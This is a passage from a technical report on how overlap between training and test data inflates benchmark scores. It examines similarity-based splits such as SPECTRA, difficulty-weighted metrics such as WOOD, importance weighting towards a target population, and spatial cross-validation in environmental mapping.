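1. Choose a property that makes two samples similar, such as having a mutation in common, and link every pair that shares it.
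2. Pick a number p between 0 and 1. Go through the samples in random order, keeping each sample reached and deleting each of its linked neighbours with probability p.
3. Divide the remaining samples into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
4. Train the model on the first part and test it on the second.
5. Do this three times for each value of p from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05.

At p = 0, nothing is deleted and the result is an ordinary random split. At p = 1, no two remaining samples are linked, so there is no overlap in the chosen property. The area under the curve of test score against p summarises the model's performance. Because p runs from 0 to 1, this area equals the average test score over p. The full procedure takes 63 training runs per model.

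Ektefaie and colleagues applied SPECTRA to 18 datasets and 19 models. Scores generally fell as train-test overlap decreased, but the size of the drop depended on the task and the model. One task was to predict from DNA whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen resistant sample a higher score than a randomly chosen susceptible one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC of logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per mutation, fell from above 0.9 at the highest overlap to 0.5 at the lowest. Two neural networks stayed above 0.7.

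The area under the logistic regression curve was still 0.86, an average that is possible only if most of the drop came near the end of the curve. A reader who saw only this average would not know that the model did no better than guessing on entirely unfamiliar mutations. This matters in practice because commercial rifampicin tests that look for the common mutations have misclassified many patients in regions where rarer ones are widespread.

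SPECTRA can also show how hard an existing benchmark is. The protein benchmark TAPE has one split that separates protein families and another that separates the broader superfamilies. Ektefaie and colleagues found that 97% of the test proteins in the family split were still similar to a training protein, as were 71% in the superfamily split. Two models were half as accurate on the superfamily split as on the family split.

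At low overlap, results can vary a lot between splits with the same p. In the rifampicin task, one network's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.08–0.10 across splits when p was 0.9 or more. This was partly because some splits had training mutations in one stretch of the gene and test mutations in another, a difference that the chosen property did not capture. A wide spread at one level of overlap can therefore indicate that the similarity measure leaves out something important.

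SPECTRA's main flaw is that it lowers overlap by deleting data. Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, tested it on eight small-molecule datasets, and performance fell as overlap decreased in all of them. But the models at low overlap also had much less training data, so the curve mixes the two effects. Some datasets ran out of molecules before p reached 1.

Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, split the data without deleting any samples. They link every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, find the groups that have no links to each other, and move the smallest groups into the test set until it holds about 20% of the data. The similarity between any test sample and any training sample therefore stays at or below the threshold. At low thresholds, though,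 chains of links can join most of the data into one group, leaving too few samples for a test set.

They also recommend choosing a similarity measure partly by how consistently performance falls as the threshold falls. This is a sensible way to find a useful measure, but it makes the resulting curve weak evidence that similarity affects performance, since a measure that showed no decline would probably not have been chosen.

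### What each method keeps the same

Dividing a fixed test set into similarity bands shows how one trained model performs at each level of similarity. This requires no retraining, so it also works for a finished model if its training data are available for comparison. SPECTRA trains a different model for each point on the curve, so it evaluates a method of building models rather than any particular model.

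Neither method isolates the effect of similarity, because both use different test samples at different points on the curve. Samples in the low-similarity bands may be mislabelled more often, and the isolated samples that remain after SPECTRA's deletions may be unusual in other ways. Isolating the effect requires controlled retraining, as in the caption-metric experiments.

### A sweep over similarity ceilings

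In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction*, Klamt, Nejdl and Tang (2026) drew a similar curve for PROTACs, molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. They had 10,748 measurements for 173 target proteins. To predict which molecules would be active, they used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They capped how similar a test molecule could be to its nearest training molecule, then lowered the cap in steps.

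| Highest similarity allowed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No limit (random splits) | 0.902 |
| 0.95 | 0.898 |
| 0.90 | 0.887 |
| 0.80 | 0.826 |
| 0.70 | 0.768 |
| 0.60 | 0.744 |
| 0.50 | 0.652 |

They describe the sweep as SPECTRA-style, but it seems to remove test molecules from ordinary random splits, which would make it closer to banding.

Excluding the near-identical molecules (similarity above 0.95) hardly changed the score. Most of the drop came at lower similarity ceilings, where the excluded molecules were related to training molecules but not copies of them. Checking only for near-duplicates would have made the random-split score look sound.

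The last value is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 0.039 across runs. There is too little data to extend the curve to lower ceilings. Typically no more than four test molecules per split had a similarity below 0.4, and often these were all active or all inactive, which leaves AUROC undefined. According to the paper's text, the 0.50 ceiling is also impossible to evaluate. However, the paper's table includes the value given above, and the explanation fits only lower ceilings.

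Klamt and colleagues also tested the model on proteins absent from its training data. Its average score per protein was 0.668, compared with 0.755 on the random split, a drop of 0.087. The random-split score of 0.902 pools all molecules, so it also reflects how well the model predicts which proteins have mostly active molecules. Comparing 0.668 with 0.902 would therefore exaggerate the drop to 0.234.

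They attribute most of the gap between random splits and new proteins to disagreement between laboratories. Different laboratories' measurements of the same compound typically differed by a factor of 3.7. If unfamiliar molecules more often come from laboratories missing from the training data, some of the decline in the table may also reflect inconsistent measurements, which a model can't be expected to predict however well it generalises.

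### The Generalization Spectrum: test items at fixed distances

Instead of measuring similarity afterwards, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, built test items at chosen distances from particular training items. They started with 64 programming-contest problems and tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, at five levels:

- **D0:** the training problem itself, solved in Python.
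- **D1:** the same problem, solved in C++.
- **D2:** a new story around the same task, with the same solution.
- **D3:** a different problem that needs the same type of algorithm.
- **D4:** a recent problem chosen without regard to the training problem.

The study compared three ways of learning from the 64 problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce reference solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and is rewarded for those that pass the tests. In-context learning involves no training; the prompt contains the related problem with its solution.

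A method that memorises more of the training problems might also do better on their variants. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues compared the two trained models at stages of training where they scored about the same on D0. The table shows the share of attempts that passed all tests when both models scored about 60% on D0. In-context learning has no training stages to choose from, so its D0 score is what the examples produced.

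| Level | Before learning | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 26% | 61% | 60% | 65% |
| D1 | 24% | 41% | 54% | 57% |
| D2 | 29% | 31% | 38% | 63% |
| D3 | 24% | 19% | 33% | 17% |
| D4 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 10% |

The starting scores in the first column are a useful control, because the D3 and D4 problems have higher difficulty ratings than the originals. Supervised fine-tuning gained 35 points on the training problems but only 2 once the story changed. Reinforcement learning improved on the starting score at every level. In-context learning did best on D1 and D2 but fell below the starting score on D3 and D4, where the example no longer contained the solution. As with models A and B, the ranking reverses as the problems become less similar to the originals. In-context learning is 25 points ahead of reinforcement learning on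 D2 and 25 points behind on D4.

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy slightly more on the unrelated problems of D4 than on D3, but with only 64 problems per level, such a small difference is uncertain. The improvement on D4 probably comes from getting better at contest problems in general. The main pattern also appeared with a second model. When the researchers trained on 256 problems instead of 64, reinforcement learning still scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on D1 and D2, but the methods scored about the same on D3 and D4.

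A similarity score based on the problem statements would miss much of this pattern. D0 and D1 have identical statements, with a cosine similarity of 1, yet the model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 20 points lower on D1. One reason seems to be that training on Python solutions interfered with its C++, since 17.6% of its D1 programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. The average similarity to the original statement was 0.51 for D2 and 0.37 for D3. The D2 problems would therefore fall in a middle or low band, even though a model that had learned the original solution could reuse it unchanged.

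## The WOOD score: weighting each sample by its difficulty

Accuracies by similarity band show where two models differ, but a leaderboard (a public ranking of models) needs one score per model. The WOOD score gives the most weight to the test samples least similar to the training data, so a model can't reach the top just by doing well on samples that resemble that data.

### The case for weighting

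Mishra and colleagues see two problems with testing generalisation on a separate OOD dataset. Finding a suitable dataset for each benchmark takes work, and there is no clear rule for how different the data must be to count as OOD. Weighting the existing test samples requires no new data, and it treats unfamiliarity as a matter of degree.

They also argue that a leaderboard should encourage generalisation as well as measure it. Suppose a test has three equal similarity bands, weighted 1, 2 and 3 from most to least similar. Raising accuracy by 1 point in the least similar band adds half a point to the weighted score, while the same improvement in the most similar band adds a sixth of a point. In plain accuracy, each would add a third of a point. Developers who want to climb the leaderboard therefore have more reason to work on unfamiliar samples, which is useful if their users will often meet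 such samples.

Weighting can't make up for kinds of samples missing from the test set. If every test review is in standard English, no choice of weights will show how a model handles dialect. Mishra and colleagues recommend adding contrast sets, which people make by slightly changing existing test samples, usually in ways that change the correct answer.

Mishra and Arunkumar built a tool that lets users choose the weights and see the resulting ranking. The 32 people from industry who evaluated it said it would cut their development and testing effort by 41% on average. This figure comes from a questionnaire, not from timed projects, so it mostly shows that they liked the idea.

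### How the formula changed

**2020.** For each test sample, let S be the sum of its similarities to the top b% of training samples. The sample's weight is p = a / S, where a is a constant that the user chooses. With E = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

score = Σ E·p,

where Σ means adding over all test samples. Mishra and colleagues also gave a stepped version,

score = A₁ + 2A₂ + 3A₃,

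where A₁ is the accuracy in the most similar band, A₂ in the middle one and A₃ in the least similar one.

Neither formula divides by the total weight. A perfect model gets 6 on the stepped version, and its score on the continuous version grows with the number of test samples. If the bands contain equal numbers of samples, the stepped score is at least three times the ordinary accuracy, since A₁ + 2A₂ + 3A₃ can't be less than A₁ + A₂ + A₃, which is three times that accuracy. But Mishra and colleagues report that the score was lower than accuracy, so they must have rescaled it.

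**2021.** Mishra and Arunkumar normalised the score and added a penalty for wrong answers. If B is a sample's average similarity to the top b% of training samples, its weight is W = a / B. The score is

score = Σ K·W / Σ d·W,

where K is the reward d for a right answer and the penalty e, which is zero or negative, for a wrong one. Users can replace the continuous weights with steps over two to seven bands. The paper lists nine combinations of weights, rewards and penalties. One of them, "penalty only", sets d to 0, which makes the denominator zero and leaves the score undefined. The main results use d = 1 and e = −1.

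**2022.** Mishra and colleagues kept the normalisation and set E to +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one:

score = Σ E·p / Σ p.

The stepped weights are again 1, 2 and 3, but they now apply to samples instead of band accuracies. A wrong answer to a difficult sample lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it, so difficult samples are both "high risk" and "high gain".

The 2020 and 2022 versions divide by the sum of the similarities, while the 2021 version divides by their average. The normalised score is the same either way, because every sum covers the same number of training samples.

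### The two models again

Take models A and B from the earlier example, with 600 test samples in the high-similarity band, 300 in the middle one and 100 in the low one. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 per sample, the total weight is 600 + 2 × 300 + 3 × 100 = 1,500. Without a penalty, the scores are

A: (588 + 2 × 240 + 3 × 50) / 1,500 = 81.2%,

B: (558 + 2 × 246 + 3 × 62) / 1,500 = 82.4%.

With a penalty of −1, A earns 1,218 points for its right answers and loses 282 for its wrong ones, for a score of 936 / 1,500 = 62.4%. B scores 64.8%.

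The table compares these scores with some alternatives. The continuous weights are based on assumed average similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in the three bands.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.8% | 86.6% |
| Equal weights, penalty of −1 | 75.6% | 73.2% |
| Continuous weights, no penalty | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Stepped weights per sample, no penalty | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Stepped weights per sample, penalty of −1 | 62.4% | 64.8% |
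| 2020 stepped formula, divided by 6 | 68.0% | 73.8% |

The 2020 formula favours B most because it weights whole bands. The 100 low-similarity samples make up half of that score, but only a fifth when the weights apply to individual samples. Both methods would give the same score if the bands were the same size.

The continuous weights are the mildest. A sample with a similarity of 0.5 counts only 1.8 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.9, and the two models score almost the same.

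### WSBias and WMProb

Mishra and Arunkumar used the same formula with two other measures in place of similarity.

**WSBias** (Weighted Spurious Bias) sets B to the success rate of the simple classifiers described earlier. A sample that all four classifiers get right has a weight of 1, and one that a single classifier gets right has a weight of 4. If none gets it right, the continuous formula divides by zero, so WSBias needs either a minimum value for B or stepped weights.

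**WMProb** (Weighted Maximum Probability) weights each sample by the model's confidence in its answer, so confident mistakes lower the score the most. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 samples right. One has a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, and the other has the reverse. With a penalty of −1 for wrong answers, the first scores (80 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.6) / (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6) = 71%, and the second scores 45%.

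On IMDb, with seven equal bands and a penalty of −1, Mishra and Arunkumar report these drops relative to accuracy:

| Score | Reported drop |
|---|---|
| WOOD | 15% |
| WSBias, classifiers trained on parts of the test set | 25–63% |
| WSBias, classifiers trained on the training set | 11–40% |
| WMProb | 5–16% |

They conclude that accuracy overstates performance and that the new scores correct this. Checking this conclusion requires separating the effect of the penalty from the effect of the weights.

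### What the penalty does on its own

Give every sample the same weight. If a model gets a share p of the samples right, it earns p and loses 1 − p, so

score = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A model with 85% accuracy therefore scores 70% before any weighting by difficulty. The score uses a different scale, on which random guessing between two equally common answers gets about 0% instead of 50%. This scale can be useful, but the 15-point drop equals the model's error rate and has nothing to do with overlap or generalisation.

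The same happens with difficulty weights. If w is the weighted accuracy without a penalty, the 2021 formula becomes

score = w + (e/d)·(1 − w).

Depending on the ratio of penalty to reward, the score can take almost any value below w. The next table applies four of Mishra and Arunkumar's settings to the example's stepped weights.

| Reward for a right answer | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
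|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 71.8% | 73.6% |
| 1 | −1 | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 43.6% | 47.2% |

B is ahead in every row. If all models share the same sample weights, a constant penalty can't change their order, because the score always rises with w.

The penalty alone could account for all of the reported 15% drop. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained the same ten types of model on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb. Accuracies ranged from 73.9% for the bag-of-words model to 92.8% for RoBERTa, averaging 81.6%. With equal weights, a penalty of −1 for each wrong answer would lower that average by 18.4 points, which is more than the whole drop reported for WOOD.

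The two sets of models weren't identical, since the weakest ones rank in a different order in Mishra and Arunkumar's results. If Mishra and Arunkumar's models averaged 85% accuracy, the penalty alone would explain a drop of 15 percentage points. If "15%" means a share of the accuracy, an average of 87% would be enough for the penalty to explain the drop. If their models' accuracies were close to those of Hendrycks and colleagues' models, the difficulty weights must have raised the scores slightly.

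Mishra and Arunkumar found that WSBias fell least for transformers and most for models that average word embeddings, and took this as a sign that simpler models rely too much on superficial patterns. The penalty would also produce this difference. With the accuracies above, an equally weighted penalty would take 7–13 points off the transformers and 24–26 points off the bag-of-words and averaging models, just because those models make more mistakes.

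In 2022, Mishra and colleagues reported that WOOD fell more on out-of-distribution data (SST-2) than on familiar data (IMDb). In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, models trained on IMDb averaged 89.6% on IMDb and 79.8% on SST-2, so the penalty alone would lower the score by about 10 points on IMDb and 20 on SST-2.

Both ranges of drops in WSBias lie above the 7–26 points that the penalty would take off, so the weights probably contributed too. The drops in WMProb are smaller than the penalty alone would produce, perhaps because the models were right more often when they were confident.

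### What the difficulty weights add

Without a penalty, the effect of the weights is easy to calculate. Take three equal bands with accuracies A₁, A₂ and A₃, from most to least similar. Then

accuracy = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / 3,

weighted accuracy = (A₁ + 2A₂ + 3A₃) / 6.

Subtract the second from the first, and the middle band cancels:

drop = (A₁ − A₃) / 6.

The weights therefore lower accuracy by exactly one sixth of the gap between the easiest and hardest bands. If a model gets 95% right in the easiest band and 65% in the hardest, its accuracy drops by 5 points. This holds for any number of equal bands with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, as long as accuracy falls by the same amount from each band to the next.

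The weights would lower accuracy by 15 points only if accuracy differed by 90 points between the easiest and hardest bands, such as 100% in the easiest and 10% in the hardest. A model with the average accuracy of 81.6% can't have such a gap. Even if it made all of its mistakes in the hardest of three bands, its accuracy there would be about 45%, and the weights would lower its overall accuracy by about 9 points.

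Real gaps can be much smaller. On IMDb, Kambhatla and colleagues found that RoBERTa was 2–6 points less accurate on the least similar samples than on the most similar ones, depending on whether the nearest neighbour had the same label. Gaps of that size would lower the score by at most 1 point.

Adding a penalty of −1 doubles the effect of the weights as well as subtracting the error rate:

total drop = (1 − accuracy) + (A₁ − A₃) / 3.

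For a model with accuracies of 95%, 85% and 75% in the three bands, the score drops from 85% to 63.3%, with 15 points of the drop coming from the penalty and 6.7 from the weights. Reports should at least include the weighted accuracy without a penalty, because this split can't be seen from the final score alone.

If a model is more accurate in the "hard" band than in the "easy" one, A₁ − A₃ is negative and the weights raise its score. Weighting by difficulty can also leave scores almost unchanged. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, it lowered the average accuracy of 25 models from 45.30% to 45.25%. The weighting there was meant to make scores more stable when different runs drew questions about better-known or lesser-known subjects, so a small change in the average was desirable.

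### What a and b control

Both the 2020 and 2022 papers describe a and b as settings that can control benchmark accuracy. In 2020 this was true of a in the continuous formula, where doubling a doubles every score. After normalisation, a has no effect:

Σ E·(a/S) / Σ (a/S) = a·Σ (E/S) / (a·Σ (1/S)) = Σ (E/S) / Σ (1/S).

It has no effect on the stepped score in any version, because the weights there are fixed at 1, 2 and 3.

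The setting b affects how much the weights differ. In the earlier example of three film reviews, the heaviest weight was 1.9 times the lightest when the similarity score used only the nearest neighbour. The ratio falls to 1.4 with the top 30% of the training data and to 1.25 with all of it. As b approaches 100%, the weights become nearly equal and the continuous score approaches its unweighted value, which is the accuracy if there is no penalty and 2 × accuracy − 1 if the penalty is −1.

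Scores rose as b grew only because the weights changed; the models' answers were the same at every b. Mishra and Arunkumar described the rise as an increase in inflation, but it doesn't measure how much the models relied on familiar data.

Stepped weights behave differently because bands of equal size always get weights of 1, 2 and 3, even if all the similarity scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51. The stepped score returns to its unweighted value only if the models become equally accurate in every band, which happens when the order of the samples is no longer related to difficulty. If the similarity scores still reflect something that affects accuracy, such as text length, some of the drop will remain.

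Continuous weights also cause problems when similarity is very low. A sample with a similarity of 0.01 has a weight of 100, as much as 90 samples with a similarity of 0.9 combined. A negative cosine similarity produces a negative weight, which would reward a wrong answer. Setting a minimum positive similarity would prevent both problems.

### Steeper weights in newer benchmarks

More recent benchmarks use many other weights. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides 500 mathematics problems into four equal levels, weighted 1, 2, 4 and 8. Experts judged the levels by how much thought and knowledge the problems require, so the weights don't depend on training data or on models' answers. Wrong answers carry no penalty. If accuracy falls evenly from level to level, the weighted score is lower than unweighted accuracy by about a quarter of the gap between the easiest and hardest levels,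 compared with a sixth for weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Other benchmarks calculate weights from how often models succeed. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes a method that weights each question by 1 divided by the share of all attempts that solved it. This formula has the same form as WOOD's continuous weight, with the solve rate in place of similarity. A minimum solve rate prevents division by zero. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on computing infrastructure, gives each check within a task a weight of 1.1 minus its pass rate.

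| Method | Source of the difficulty score | Heaviest weight divided by lightest |
|---|---|---|
| WOOD, three steps | Similarity to the training data | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Human judgement | 8 |
| *InfraBench* | Share of attempts that fail | Up to 11 |
| *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* | Share of attempts that succeed | Depends on the minimum solve rate |

Steep weights can change a score a lot. In *InfraBench*, an agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest one falls from 87.5% to about 53%. The formula gives this score if no attempts pass the hardest check and about 92% pass each of the others. *RankLLM* (2026), which also takes question difficulty into account, ranks a model with 20.2% accuracy above one with 30.49%.

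WOOD penalizes mistakes on difficult samples most heavily, while *WorldReasonBench* (2026) does the opposite. Its difficulty-weighted score for video generators gives an easy question a weight of 0.8 if the model gets it right and 1.5 if it gets it wrong. A model that is right on 80% of the easy questions scores 0.8 × 80 / (0.8 × 80 + 1.5 × 20) = 68% on them. Either choice can be sensible, because a mistake on an easy question may be a sign of a basic fault, while one on an unfamiliar question may do more harm if nobody is likely to notice it.

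### Why a lower score is not a truer one

Mishra and colleagues present the lower scores as evidence that WOOD reduces inflation. But a higher penalty or steeper weights would lower the scores further, even with the same models and training data. A score corrects for inflation only if it is closer to some quantity that researchers could in principle measure, such as the accuracy a model would have had without the overlap.

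The example from the start of the report makes a simple test. A model gets 95% right on 200 duplicated questions and 70% right on 800 new ones, for an accuracy of 75%. Suppose all the duplicates fall in the most similar of three equal bands and the new questions are equally hard in every band. The accuracies in the bands are then 85%, 70% and 70%, and stepped weights without a penalty give

(85 + 2 × 70 + 3 × 70) / 6 = 72.5%.

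This removes half of the 5-point gap between the reported score and accuracy on new questions. With a penalty of −1, the score is 45%, which is 25 points below accuracy on new questions. The same penalty would also reduce the score of a model with 70% accuracy and no overlap to 40%.

Even the partial correction depends on the duplicates having high similarity scores, which they may not have when b is large. If the duplicates are spread evenly over the three bands, each band has an accuracy of 75% and the weights don't correct the inflation. If the model would have got 95% of the duplicated questions right anyway, the unweighted 75% was already correct.

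A weighted score can estimate performance on a different mix of samples instead of correcting for overlap. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes any benchmark score as an average over difficulty levels, with each level weighted by its number of questions. Changing the weights changes the mix of difficulties that the score represents. The new score may be higher or lower than the original, and it is a better estimate only if its mix is closer to the one that matters to the user.

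When that mix is unknown, Sun and colleagues recommend giving equal weight to every part of the difficulty scale. If the three bands in the two-model example cover equal parts of the scale, A scores (98 + 80 + 50) / 3 = 76% and B scores 79%. This default gives extra weight to whichever difficulty levels have few questions, whereas WOOD favours difficult samples. On a very hard benchmark, the levels with few questions would be the easy ones. Sun and colleagues examined 25 popular benchmarks and found that 10 were far from an even spread of difficulty, so plain accuracy on those 10 already favours some levels heavily.

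## Choosing weights to match the data a model will meet

Every set of weights makes a score represent some mix of samples, so a sensible way to choose weights is to decide on the mix first. Statisticians use the term *target population* for the data on which someone wants to know a model's performance. For a film-review classifier, it might be all the reviews one website will receive next year. Once the composition of the target population is known, the weights can be calculated from it, and nobody has to decide whether an unfamiliar sample should count two or three times as much as a familiar one.

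### From target shares to weights

Divide the samples into kinds, such as similarity bands. Let pₖ be the share of the test set that belongs to kind k, qₖ the share of the target population that does, and aₖ the model's accuracy on that kind. Then

accuracy on the test set = Σ pₖ·aₖ,

accuracy on the target population = Σ qₖ·aₖ.

Multiplying and dividing each term of the second sum by pₖ gives

accuracy on the target population = Σ pₖ·(qₖ/pₖ)·aₖ.

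This is the ordinary test average, except that each sample of kind k counts qₖ/pₖ times. That ratio is the sample's importance weight.

Suppose someone choosing between models A and B expects half of their data to have low similarity to the training set.

| Similarity band | Share of the test | Share of the target | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 20% | 1/3 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 1 |
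| Low | 10% | 50% | 5 |

With the band accuracies from before, the scores are

A: 0.2 × 98 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 68.6%,

B: 0.2 × 93 + 0.3 × 82 + 0.5 × 62 = 74.2%.

A leads by 1.2 points in plain accuracy, but B should be 5.6 points ahead on this user's data. A's expected score on that data is 19.2 points below its plain accuracy only because the mix is different.

The user can estimate the target shares without labels by collecting 500 typical inputs, computing their similarity scores against the training data and counting how many fall in each band. A share of 50% then has a margin of error of about 4 points, and moving 4 points from the low band to the high one would change A's score by about 2 points. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies the same idea to code-writing models, predicting how well a model will do on new prompts by reweighting its results on existing ones.

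### Two conditions

The test set must contain every kind of sample in the target population. If a kind is missing, pₖ is zero and its weight is undefined. Even a kind that is present gets a very large weight if it is rare in the test set.

The model must also be equally accurate on test samples and target samples of the same kind. This condition can easily fail, even when the similarity scores are identical. For example, the low-similarity reviews in the test might be about silent films while the user's are in dialect, and the model's accuracy on the two could be quite different. The condition also fails if the high band contains copies of training samples and the user's reviews will all be new, because part of A's 98% then comes from recall that will not help the user. In that case, the duplicates should be a separate kind with a target share of zero.

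Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs between the training data and the target data, but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, weighted each training sample by how common its input is in the target data relative to the training data. With enough data, this weighting yields the version of the model that best fits the target data, even if no version fits perfectly, but the results can be unstable.

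*Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) uses the same ratio for evaluation. Cross-validation repeatedly holds out a different part of the data, trains on the rest and tests on the held-out part. Weighting each held-out error by the ratio gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error on the target population. The proof is the same cancellation of pₖ shown above, written for continuous inputs. It works for any type of model and any measure of error, provided the ratio is finite and known.

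In one of their simulations, the 150 available samples had inputs centred on 1, but the model had to predict for inputs centred on 2. When ordinary cross-validation was used to choose how strongly to weight the training samples, the average test error was 0.356. With weighted cross-validation it was 0.077, and the best possible choice would have given 0.069.

With a few bands, estimating the ratio only requires counting the samples in each. With many features, it is hard because almost every sample is unique. *Mandoline* (2021) has users define slices, which are groups they expect to matter, and compares how common these are in a labelled set and an unlabelled target set. Its estimates are only as good as the slices. Similarity bands are also slices, so they will miss any difference between the test and target data that the similarity score does not reflect.

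### What unequal weights cost

With a weight of 5, one lucky guess counts as five right answers, so unequal weights make a score less precise. Suppose the results on different samples are independent and equally variable, with variance σ². The weighted average then has variance

σ²·Σw² / (Σw)².

A plain average of n samples has variance σ²/n. The two are equal if

n = (Σw)² / Σw²,

and this n is the effective sample size. For the target above it is

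(600 × 1/3 + 300 × 1 + 100 × 5)² / (600 × 1/9 + 300 × 1 + 100 × 25) = 1,000,000 / 2,867 ≈ 349.

The 1,000 weighted samples therefore give about as much precision as 349 equally weighted ones. A's margin of error grows from 2.0 points for its plain accuracy to 4.9 points for its weighted score.

This is a rule of thumb. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) assumes the squared errors are unrelated to the weights, but here they are related. A's results vary most in the low band, where it is right half the time and the weights are largest. Summing qₖ²·aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ over the bands, where nₖ is the number of test samples in each, avoids the assumption and gives a margin of 5.1 points. The difference is small here, but in other cases it can be large and in either direction. According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*,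 unequal weights can even be efficient, for example in a survey of businesses whose answers vary much more in some industries than in others.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) lists more serious faults. The formula uses only the weights, so its result is the same whatever the score measures and can't show that the samples are poorly chosen. Suppose the test had no low-similarity samples, and someone weighted the other 900 to match the rest of the target, which is 40% high-similarity and 60% middle-similarity. The effective sample size would be 682, nearly twice as large as before, although the score would ignore half of the target population.

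B's 5.6-point lead depends almost entirely on the 100 low-similarity samples, which contribute 6 points to it. With the 18–6 split from the earlier comparison, the margin of error on those 6 points is about 4.7 points. With the 31–19 split, it is about 6.8 points, which is larger than the lead.

Labeling about 350 samples drawn at random from the target population is a better option for users who can get the labels. These samples would estimate accuracy as precisely as the 1,000 weighted ones, without requiring either of the two conditions.

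### The target behind the WOOD weights

Reversing this arithmetic gives the target population that a set of weights implies. Each band's share of that population is its weight times its number of test samples, divided by the sum of these products across all bands. In the example, WOOD's stepped weights of 1, 2 and 3 give products of 600, 600 and 300, or shares of 40%, 40% and 20%.

| Implied target (high, middle, low) | Source | Effective sample size | Model A | Model B |
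|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | A user with mostly familiar data | 857 | 92.9% | 89.8% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | Plain accuracy | 1,000 | 87.8% | 86.6% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | WOOD, stepped weights per sample | 833 | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | Equal shares | 600 | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | A user with mostly unfamiliar data | 349 | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| 17%, 33%, 50% | WOOD, 2020 stepped formula | 343 | 68.0% | 73.8% |

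The 2020 formula happens to give nearly the right result for the user with mostly unfamiliar data. It would badly mislead the user in the first row, for whom the right weights raise both scores above plain accuracy. WOOD's weights always shift weight towards unfamiliar samples, so they can only lower the score of a model that is less accurate on those samples.

The implied target also changes with the test set. On a test with three equally sized bands, the per-sample weights of 1, 2 and 3 imply shares of 17%, 33% and 50% instead of 40%, 40% and 20%. Stepped WOOD scores from two benchmarks may therefore reflect quite different populations.

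### The same problem in mapmaking

Environmental scientists have argued about this problem for years. They train a model on measurements from a limited number of places and use it to predict values everywhere on a map. Distance to the nearest measurement serves as a similarity score, since predictions tend to be worse far from any training data.

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) describes the dispute over cross-validation. Researchers agree that the ideal test is an independent random sample of the mapped area, but such a sample is often unavailable. Ordinary cross-validation holds out measurements at random. If the measurements come in clusters, nearly every held-out one has a close neighbour in the training data, which makes the test too easy. Spatial cross-validation holds out whole regions, which often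 makes the test harder than the model's actual task. For one model of forest biomass in central Africa, the share of variation explained (R²) ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation method.

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, keep the held-out errors and change their weights. Their simpler method, distance-weighted cross-validation, sorts distances into a few classes. It chooses weights that add up to 1 and satisfy one equation for each class:

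total weight of the held-out points in the class = share of map locations in the class.

If 30% of the map is more than 20 km from a station, the held-out points at that distance together get 30% of the total weight. The estimated error is Σ wᵢ·Lᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of held-out point i and Lᵢ is its squared error. The square root of this sum gives an error in the original units.

Target-weighted cross-validation adds equations for other properties, such as altitude or population density. It solves them by raking, a method from survey statistics that adjusts the weights until all the totals match. For example, if the map is 80% rural and 70% far from any station, raking adjusts the weights of the held-out points until rural points make up 80% of the total weight and points far from any station make up 70%.

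| Kind of place | Held-out points | Share after raking | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, near a station | 60 | 10% | 1/6 |
| Urban, far from a station | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Rural, near a station | 20 | 20% | 1 |
| Rural, far from a station | 10 | 60% | 6 |

The rural rows add up to 80% and the far rows to 70%, as required. The effective sample size is about 26. But raking matches only these totals. A map where every city has a station nearby could have the same totals, with 20% urban and near, 10% rural and near, and 70% rural and far. Raking would give it the same weights.

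### What the simulations found

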